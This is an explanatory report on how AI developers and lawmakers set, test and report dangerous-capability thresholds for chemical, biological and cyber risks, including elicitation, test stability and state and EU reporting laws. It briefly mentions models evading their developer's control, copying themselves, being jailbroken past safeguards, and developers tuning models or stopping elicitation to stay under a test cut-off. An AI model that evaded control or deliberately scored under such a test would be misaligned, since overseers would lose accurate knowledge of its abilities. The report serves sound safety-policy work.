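# How stable are dangerous-capability thresholds? Setting, testing and reporting chemical, biological and cyber capability limits for AI models

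## What a capability threshold is and what it means for a test to be stable

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers a stated action. Developers, and in some places governments, set this level before anyone tests the model. The action may be stronger protection against misuse, tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a delay in release or a report to an authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* that companies typically test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automate cyberattacks or carry out AI research on its own.

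The practice grew out of voluntary company policies. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes its September 2023 policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, lists twelve companies with such policies. Most contain thresholds that the companies compare with test results.

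Thresholds can be based on compute or risk instead of capability. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes compute thresholds, which are set by the amount of computation used in training. Compute is easy to measure, but a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. Risk thresholds cap the probability and size of harm, as aviation regulators cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI has no comparable record of failures from which to estimate these numbers. Capability thresholds are a compromise, since capability is more closely related to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. The Forum lists how to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold as an open question.

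A reporting trigger, by contrast, is a fact that makes a report to an authority compulsory. It can be a capability finding, an incident or the amount of compute used in training.

### From a feared harm to an action

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, gives an invented example that covers most of the steps. The harm is an attack with a dangerous pathogen. In the threat model, a description of who might cause the harm and how, a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to synthesise an agent from the most tightly controlled tier of a US government list. The example assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups. A developer can then define the threshold as the point at which the model gives PhD-level advice on those techniques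 in a form that a novice can use.

Such a threshold is based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools such as internet search. If novices with the model complete a laboratory procedure twice as often as novices with a search engine, the difference is uplift. If both groups do equally well, there is no uplift, even if the model's answers are expert. Uplift also depends on who is using the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno pictures each actor on a ladder below a gate. Some rungs are already in place (money, expertise, materials, staff), and a model adds more. The same troubleshooting advice may bring a trained virologist with a laboratory to the gate but leave a novice without materials far below it.

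A model may also reach the same harm by several routes. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from the AI security testing company Irregular, treats a risk as present when a model has any one complete set of the abilities that a threat model requires. Skill at writing deceptive emails alone does not let a model attack a large corporate network unaided, but the risk changes dramatically if the model also has basic knowledge of how to exploit software flaws and move from machine to machine. A threshold that names a single skill can therefore miss a dangerous combination.

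Evaluators cannot lawfully or safely test the harm itself, so they use a proxy task, a safe substitute for the harmful one. In the invented example, the model reads a short description of a virology experiment and answers questions about what went wrong. In cybersecurity, the proxy may be a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string, or a cyber range, a simulated network where it must carry out a multi-step attack. Every proxy relies on an assumption about how well it represents the harmful task. McCaslin and colleagues include a reason to doubt this assumption in their example, where about 30% of the questions concern a narrow group of techniques that most misuse would probably not involve.

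Evaluators then have to turn the answers into a score, which they can do in more than one way. In a 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. It averages the model's success rate within each level, adds the averages to get L, and converts L into hours as 4^L / 60. For example, a model with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 at the five lowest levels and 0 at the top two has an L of 3.3, or a score of 1.7 hours. Evaluators could instead ask whether the model ever succeeds. METR advises against a threshold of that kind because the result depends so much on chance, although it concedes that for a task such as building a bioweapon, one success in many attempts is what matters.

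A test score can't be used to judge whether a model has reached the threshold until someone sets a cut-off. In the example, the cut-off is 60%, which is what human novices score. The developer takes a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, and a score of 60% or more as some evidence that it has the ability, which calls for further tests. The threshold is defined in words and the cut-off is a number, so choosing a cut-off that matches the threshold is a matter of judgment. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to set the cut-off before they run the test, because this promotes impartiality. The Frontier Model Forum is less sure about fixing everything in advance, because evaluators often discover a test's flaws only while they are running it.

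The final steps are to decide and to act. Some developers separate the people who test from the people who decide, to shield the testers from project pressure. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out much the same sequence for the companies that sign it. These companies identify and analyse the risks, partly by testing the model, and judge whether the result is acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and begin again. They report what they did to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models.

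### What a failed attempt proves

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the work evaluators do to bring out what it can do through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or more compute. For example, evaluators might retrain a model to stop refusing questions about pathogens, because refusals would hide what it knows. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It lets the model run a command, read the error message and try again, instead of only describing the command. A token budget limits how much text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), the model may read and write in one attempt. A model that runs out of budget halfway through a simulated attack fails, even if it would have finished with twice as much.

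This makes success stronger evidence than failure. If a model completes a task, it can do the task, barring luck or memorised answers. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the prompt, scaffold or budget that would have brought it out. Write s(e) for the score that a model reaches under elicitation e, and C for the best score that any elicitation could reach. Each test shows that C is at least s(e), so the highest score so far is a lower bound on C. To show that C is below a cut-off, evaluators would need to know how the model would score under every method they have not tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests cannot establish upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it could be. The elicitation gap is the difference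 between what a test showed and what more or better elicitation would have shown.

Rule-in tests, which can show that a model has crossed a threshold, therefore differ from rule-out tests, which can show that it has not. A trial could rule a capability in if novices with the model completed a safe stand-in for the whole dangerous procedure and novices without it failed. The 60% quiz is a rule-out test. Answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that fails the quiz is unlikely to be able to give that help.

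Even this reasoning assumes that the evaluators tried properly, and anyone ruling out a capability has to limit how much effort they spend looking for it. For misuse by humans, Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators need to find only what attackers could find, not everything a model could do. Evaluators can have an advantage over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose most of it if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. METR suggests as a rule of thumb that if a team at the developer cannot elicit much greater capabilities in a month, that is moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. It adds that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress may later make the gains easy.

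More modestly, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish capability results as lower bounds, together with the elicitation conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that without those conditions, a claim about a model applies only to the configuration tested.

The lower-bound argument can obscure a weakness in ruling a capability in. Success proves that the model can do the proxy task, but concluding that it could cause the harm still depends on the assumption that links the two. A high score on an easy quiz removes the case for ruling a capability out but is not enough to rule it in. Anthropic describes this situation in biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not show that the risk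 is high. A developer in that position may make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as over the threshold because the evidence cannot show that it is under it.

### Same model, same verdict

A threshold test is stable if a model with fixed weights gets the same verdict when the circumstances of testing change. If the developer trains the model further and the verdict changes, the test may have detected a real difference in the model. Four circumstances can vary while the weights stay fixed.

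The result of a test can depend on the method. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches: comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model already judged safe, testing for a specific skill that experts regard as the bottleneck, and simulating a large part of the threat. A model might outscore the earlier model, lack the bottleneck skill and still help novices through the simulation in a way nobody expected. Three teams, each using a different one of these defensible methods, would then disagree about the model.

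Elicitation effort can vary while the questions stay the same. For example, one team might test the released model with its refusals in place, while another removes them and adds a scaffold. Results also vary between samples because language models choose their words partly by chance. METR reports large differences in success between repeated runs, even with identical agents and prompts. When experts grade written protocols, scores also depend on the grader, since two experts may mark the same answer differently.

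The date of a test matters even if the model doesn't change. Users find better prompts and programmers build better tools, often soon after a release, so a model may be able to do things months later that it couldn't do at launch. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum suggests a safety margin or an expiry date on the result. Uplift can also fall, because the model's advantage shrinks if the tools people would otherwise use improve.

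This variation changes a verdict only if it moves the score across the threshold. Suppose two teams test the same model against the 60% cut-off. If they get 31% and 43%, both rule the capability out despite the twelve-point difference. If they get 58% and 62%, the difference is only four points, but one team rules the capability out and the other has to keep testing. Stability therefore depends on both the test and the model, and a test that gave consistent verdicts on weak models may give inconsistent ones as later models approach the cut-off. How much margin is needed depends on the source of the variation. Ten points may be ample to cover chance differences between a few runs, but far too little to cover the gain from a better scaffold.

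A stable verdict can still be wrong. If every team uses the same poor scaffold, they will all agree that the model falls short of the threshold. The theory behind school and licensing exams measures stability and correctness separately. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines both in its glossary. Decision consistency is whether repeated tests would sort candidates the same way, and classification accuracy is whether they would sort them correctly. Agreement between tests is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the tests don't share the same faults.

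### The price of each error

A developer can wrongly conclude that a model is below a capability threshold or that it has crossed one. In the first case, the developer releases a model that can do what the threshold describes, or guards it too lightly. The developer can add safeguards after learning of the mistake if the model runs on its own servers, but it usually cannot take back weights it has published.

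The Forum notes that developers may prefer to include too many models in their closer assessments, since missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra tests. That reasoning holds when a false alarm leads only to more tests, but restrictions also burden other people. Musheno warns against over-restricting models with cyber skills, because defenders use the same skills to find and repair flaws. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* recognise the value of reducing biological risk without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in medicine.

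METR would set early thresholds very conservatively and accept the false alarms, provided that developers often respond to a crossing by pausing to build a better test before they take expensive action against a risk that may not exist. METR also warns that a developer allowed to replace the test after an unwelcome result has both the motive and the opportunity to build one that the model passes as safe. Anthropic says that precautionary designations let it put safeguards on its own models while it was still in doubt, but that because of this doubt it had only a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

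## Writing the threshold before the tests are run

A typical company threshold for chemical, biological or cyber capabilities specifies an actor who might misuse the model, a task, and sometimes a baseline, meaning the tools the actor would have without the model. Few thresholds include a number, so the testers have to choose the cut-off.

### The thresholds side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It has no cyber threshold. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with a California law and which sorts capabilities into tiers.

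OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability, two of which are biological and chemical capability and cybersecurity. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI explains that a High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical one could introduce unprecedented ways. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High level for biology and chemistry, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) paraphrases the Critical level for cyber.

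Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes scenarios that could lead to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of Meta's cyber outcomes, "Cyber 1".

| Threshold | Actor | Task | Baseline | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated | None |
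| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | A world with only the AI models of 2023 | Such specialists number, for example, in the hundreds |
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | None |
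| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | The model, with little or no human guidance | Find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets | None stated | None |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | The model, fully automated | Break into a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice | None stated | None |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, classifies the levels for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as qualitative thresholds for uplift.

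CB-2 is the most detailed of these thresholds because Anthropic explains its terms in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. The weapon must be capable of consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Meta is the most specific about the target, which has the latest security updates and requires a second proof of identity at login.

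The baselines differ in ways that could change a result. OpenAI's dates from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, while Anthropic's for CB-2 includes the chatbots of 2023. Both companies have good reason to use a past baseline. If developers compared their models with today's tools, including rival models, each could truthfully report that its model added little, even while novices became far more capable than they had been a few years earlier.

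However, a frozen baseline becomes harder to recreate over time. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so evaluators have to build an artificial control group that works without those answers. CB-1 states no baseline, so one team could give its control group a search engine, another could provide last year's best public model, and both would be following the policy.

The OpenAI and Meta cyber thresholds in the table concern what a model can do largely by itself, so evaluators can test them without a control group. But a model could make mediocre criminals far more productive and still fall below both thresholds because it needs a person at every stage. OpenAI's High level for cyber, which is about removing existing bottlenecks, comes closer to covering that case. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that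 developers state their assumptions about the whole range of attackers, from novices to the organised groups known as advanced persistent threats.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. For CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) and controls against theft of the weights. For CB-2, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's High level calls for security controls and safeguards against misuse, while its Critical level calls for halting development, so the meaning of a few words can determine whether work on a model stops.

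### Words with two readings

The word "significantly" in CB-1 could refer to a ratio or to a difference. Suppose that 1% of novices complete a dangerous procedure without the model and 3% with it. Their success rate has tripled, but 97% still fail. If the rates are instead 40% and 50%, the rise is 10 percentage points rather than two, but the success rate has increased by only a quarter. Two evaluators could disagree about which of these results is significant, and a statistician might call even a tiny difference significant if it is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance has the same ambiguity, as does "material" uplift.

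The cyber threshold's wording is unclear about how much a person may help. Help Net Security's paraphrase is that a Critical model works with little or no human guidance. *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 announcement in which OpenAI first placed a model at this level, describes the model as working "without a person guiding each step". An operator who checks on an attack twice a day and redirects the model after a dead end isn't guiding each step, but may be giving more than "little" guidance.

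The two descriptions also differ on what the model must be able to do. In the paraphrase, a model qualifies by finding unknown flaws or by carrying out attacks. OpenAI's announcement describes a model that both finds flaws and develops ways to exploit them, across "many" well-protected systems. A model that finds flaws but can't exploit them would fit only the paraphrase. Journalists' wording doesn't bind OpenAI, but readers outside the company often have to rely on it.

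The word "reliably" is unclear when applied to safeguards. Anthropic recommends that, once models reach CB-2, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to "reliably jailbreak" them, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. An attacker whose jailbreak works only one time in twenty, which sounds unreliable, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts (1 − 0.95^20).

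Rewording a threshold can change whether a model meets it, even if nobody retests the model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published in February, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and the potential damage was far beyond that of COVID-19. In May the company lowered the required harm to a level comparable to COVID-19 and changed the required help, so that a model must now be able to stand in for a scarce, world-leading specialist. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to company documents, records that Anthropic considers the revision a clarification, not a change of substance.

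That description is hard to accept for models near the threshold. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing a top specialist could cross the February threshold but not the May one. A model that replaces the specialist, but only for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, could do the reverse.

### How outside assessors graded the wording

Stelling and colleagues, working at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, compared the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each company on each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, where 0% meant no mention and 100% meant an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded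 "we may". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed every score for consistency.

The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

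Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation, the area where companies have the least to copy from one another. The median score there was 17%, and a company that adopted all of the best existing commitments would score only 39%. OpenAI scored 28%, Meta 27%, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind 21% each. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depend on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. The Future of Life Institute similarly found OpenAI's High and Critical levels mainly qualitative and not clearly linked to particular tests.

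These scores measure how much a company has promised in writing, not how safe its models are. A company can earn a good score for a precise threshold that it has set too high to catch a dangerous model, as the researchers acknowledge. The rankings also depend on what assessors count. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the written frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The finding about subjective wording is more reliable than the rankings because anyone can check it against the documents. It needs some updating, since the study covered Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, before Anthropic added the current footnotes to CB-2.

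### Ways to set the line

A developer can work backwards from the harm it is trying to prevent. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state how much risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity, and to derive their thresholds from that. Severity might mean deaths for biological risks and economic damage for cyber risks. Suppose that N groups attempt a biological attack each year, and that each has a chance r of getting through every step except the laboratory work. Let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of completing the laboratory work without the model and with it, and let H be the deaths from a successful attack. The expected number of extra deaths each year is then

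N × r × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

With invented values of N = 2, r = 1% and H = 1,000, a developer that will accept at most three extra expected deaths a year can allow an uplift on the laboratory step of 3 / (2 × 0.01 × 1,000) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

The calculation gives a reason for the number, and critics can dispute each input. But the result is very sensitive to those inputs. If ten groups try each year instead of two, the permitted uplift falls from 15 points to 3, and nobody knows N or r that precisely. The formula also ignores the model's help with the other steps. None of the twelve companies publishes probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, according to Stelling and colleagues, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has privately done this kind of calculation.

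Past attacks can supply some of the inputs. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers identify worst-case cyber outcomes partly from cases such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and the NotPetya malware of 2017. These cases show what damage is possible, and records of failed attempts can suggest how often unaided groups succeed. Cyberattacks are common enough for such base rates to be of some use, but catastrophic biological attacks are so rare that one more or one fewer would greatly change the estimate. Even a good base rate is drawn from a time before the new model existed, and the model might tempt more people to attempt an attack.

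Thresholds based on past progress can also be ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity, which needn't have the same effect. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement. It revised the threshold again in July, after discussions about a case in which AI speeds up research but other factors slow it by as much. That case now falls below the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

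A simpler approach is to require a minimum effect size, such as a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of novices who complete a task. The developer needn't estimate how many attackers exist, and evaluators know what size of effect to look for. But the number is only a convention unless it is based on a calculation of harm. Smaller effects also require larger trials. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without the model. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, about 100 people in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 15% takes nearly 700 in each group. A developer may therefore be tempted to choose an effect large enough to detect in a small trial, even if a smaller effect would be dangerous.

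Developers can also set an alarm line below the threshold. When a model reaches that line, the developer examines it more closely and starts preparing safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic converted its threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running, into a checkpoint of this kind. The company had concluded that reaching the level it originally chose didn't automatically justify stronger safeguards.

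The gap between the two lines is a safety margin. Stelling and colleagues favour margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, but it is difficult to decide how wide the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. For example, three times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient make a ninefold increase. The buffer was meant to let the tests give warning well before further scaling could carry a model over the threshold.

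Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer in October 2024 and asked instead for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company admitted that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed" to establish the margin. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques couldn't produce confident predictions. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 let a model keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

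Anthropic judged that the lapse posed minimal risk because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. But under the replacement, outsiders cannot tell whether a margin has shrunk. A margin set in points on a particular test would be easier to check than one set in compute, though it would still have to cover gains from better elicitation.

### The case against exact numbers

Anthropic's experience with the buffer is part of a wider argument against precise thresholds. When the company stopped specifying tests in advance, it explained that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be triggered well below the level of real concern. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. A number that seemed sensible for 2023 models might commit a company to a poor test for years, or to expensive and unnecessary safeguards.

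An exact number also gives developers a score to stay below. If 60% on a known quiz triggers costly safeguards, a team can filter the training data until the model scores 58%, without removing related abilities that the quiz doesn't cover. Or it can stop looking for better prompts once the score nears 60%. Outsiders can reduce this problem by keeping the questions secret from the developer, but not if the developer writes the quiz.

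Vague wording has drawbacks too. Anthropic's current policy asks for a strong argument that risks are low, without specifying the tests, and the company acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good assessment. Developers also still have an incentive to avoid crossing a threshold, and vague wording lets them see the result first and then decide that the uplift wasn't "significant".

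Publishing numerical thresholds at least lets outsiders see when a developer drops them. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The timing doesn't prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but outsiders could compare them with Grok 4's results only because the draft had included numbers.

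Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. Rewriting a framework may be reasonable, but a developer also has the most to gain from moving its thresholds at that point. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But it also raises the concern that other developers will treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

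The objections to numbers apply mostly to test questions, scaffolds and forecasts of scaling, which go out of date within months. They apply less to stating who the actor is, what the comparison is and how large an effect matters, because a better test doesn't change these. A developer can commit publicly to those three parts and leave evaluators free to improve the test, provided it also publishes a rule for changing the threshold.

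### An illustration: rewriting a vague threshold

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A company begins with this threshold: "The model provides material uplift to novices seeking to produce a biological weapon."

1. The company defines a novice as someone with an undergraduate degree in biology and no laboratory work beyond their course. This excludes both complete beginners and trained virologists.

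2. It replaces weapon production with a proxy task. Outside experts choose a harmless laboratory procedure that needs the same difficult techniques, and they write down what counts as completing it.

3. It fixes the baseline. The control group may use textbooks and a search engine, but no AI model of any date. The other group has all this and the new model, with its refusals removed.

4. It replaces "material" with a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of people who complete the procedure. The number comes from the harm calculation above, which the company publishes so that others can challenge it.

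5. It decides what to do about chance. Each group has 100 people, and the company calculates a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of values for the true difference that are reasonably compatible with the result. If the whole interval is below 15 points, the model is below the threshold. If the whole interval is above 15, the model has crossed it. If the interval includes 15, the company applies the safeguards until a larger trial gives a clearer answer.

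6. It adds an alarm line, because a laboratory trial takes months and a quiz takes hours. The company takes the 60% cut-off of the troubleshooting quiz and subtracts ten points for better prompts that someone might find before the next test and five for chance, so a score of 45% starts the trial.

7. It limits its own freedom to revise. Anyone who changes the threshold must publish the old and new versions together, with the verdict that each gives for the latest model.

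Step 5 has the largest effect on the verdict. Suppose 10% of the control group complete the procedure. If 15% of the group with the model do so, the difference is 5 points and the interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 14, so the model is below the threshold. If 40% do so, the interval runs from about 19 to 41, and the model has crossed the threshold. If 20% do so, the interval runs from about 0 to 20, and the result is inconclusive. To rule out a 15-point effect when 20% succeed, the company would need about 385 people in each group.

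The rewritten threshold reads:

> A model crosses this threshold if biology graduates without further laboratory experience complete the chosen procedure at least 15 percentage points more often with the model than with textbooks and a search engine alone. The company tests this in a trial with at least 100 people in each group, which it starts when the model scores 45% on the troubleshooting quiz. If the 95% interval for the difference includes 15 points, the company treats the model as over the threshold until a larger trial excludes that value.

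Evaluators could still disagree about whether the harmless procedure is a fair substitute for the dangerous one, and a critic could reject the estimate of two attempted attacks a year. These disagreements would be about a specific procedure and a specific figure, so each side could work out how far the threshold would move if the other were right.

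## Which findings the law requires developers to report

A developer that publishes a threshold has not necessarily promised to tell an authority when a model crosses it. As of November 2026, European Union and Californian law require developers to report on their most advanced models, and New York law will do the same from January 2027. The main reporting triggers are training compute, revenue and incidents. A test result that shows a dangerous capability matters mostly through the developer's own framework. The US government has separately ordered a cyber capability threshold, but the test behind it is classified and developers take part voluntarily.

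### What brings a developer under each law

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

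The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice commits signatories to give the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model in the EU. The report covers the model's risks, the test results and the reasons for judging the risks acceptable. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

California's compute figure is ten times higher. Under Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year are classed as "large" and have more duties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on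 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the law the first of its kind in the country. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two figures. An earlier version defined large developers by compute, but an amendment changed the measure to revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Large developers must also file a statement of their owners and contacts every two years and help pay for the office that administers the law. Illinois has its own version, Senate Bill 315. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi et al. (2026), describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as similar to California's and inspired by it.

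| Law | Who must report | What they report | Recipient | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | That the model is above the figure | European Commission | 2 weeks | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Act, through the Code | Signatories with such models | Model report | AI Office | By release in the EU | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Act, through the Code | Signatories with such models | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 August 2025 |
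| California SB 53 | Large developers (10^26 operations and $500 million) | Summary of risk assessments and their results | The public | By release | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | All frontier developers (10^26 operations) | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
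| New York RAISE Act | Large developers (same figures) | The same two summaries | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | By release; every 3 months, or another schedule the office accepts | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The same office | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Both states also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

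President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used the threshold of 10^26 operations. It required developers to tell the federal government about models above that threshold and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and changing the prompt or scaffold afterwards doesn't affect it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how complex the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability threshold would do worse on the first two points, since developers can't test a model before they train it.

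However, the count covers only training, so it misses whatever a model gains afterwards from a better scaffold or more time on each attempt.

The compute and revenue thresholds don't measure what a model can do, as two hypothetical companies show. The first has $2 billion in revenue and trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Its tests show that the model gives novices substantial help in making a known pathogen. If the company releases the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission and assess the risk, but neither state law covers the model. The second, a start-up with $50 million in revenue, gets the same result from a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. In California it must publish a short report with details such as the release date and supported languages. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but it has no duty to report the result.

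### Where a capability finding comes in

California requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer chooses the thresholds itself. When it releases a model, it must summarise the assessments its framework calls for and their results. New York has the same rules.

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model has more time, and the authorities may first learn of it from a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. In California the developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York's office has to agree to the change. The summaries are confidential, and both states exempt them from public-records requests.

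The state laws describe dangerous abilities in their definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight (for example, in a cyberattack), or by evading its developer's or user's control. This resembles a capability threshold, but the laws don't require a separate report when a test shows that a model fits the description.

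The definition includes a kind of baseline, because it excludes risks from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This is closer to OpenAI's 2021 baseline than to a comparison with last year's chatbots. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to advice on a particular failed experiment, since no website is likely to contain that advice even if textbooks cover the general principles.

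Capability has a larger legal role in the EU, where a capability finding can bring a model under the law. The Act's criterion is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute above 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that it does, and the Commission can designate a model below that level using benchmark results among other evidence. Because the comparison is with other models, the standard rises as the most advanced models improve, even if the amount of help an attacker needs stays the same.

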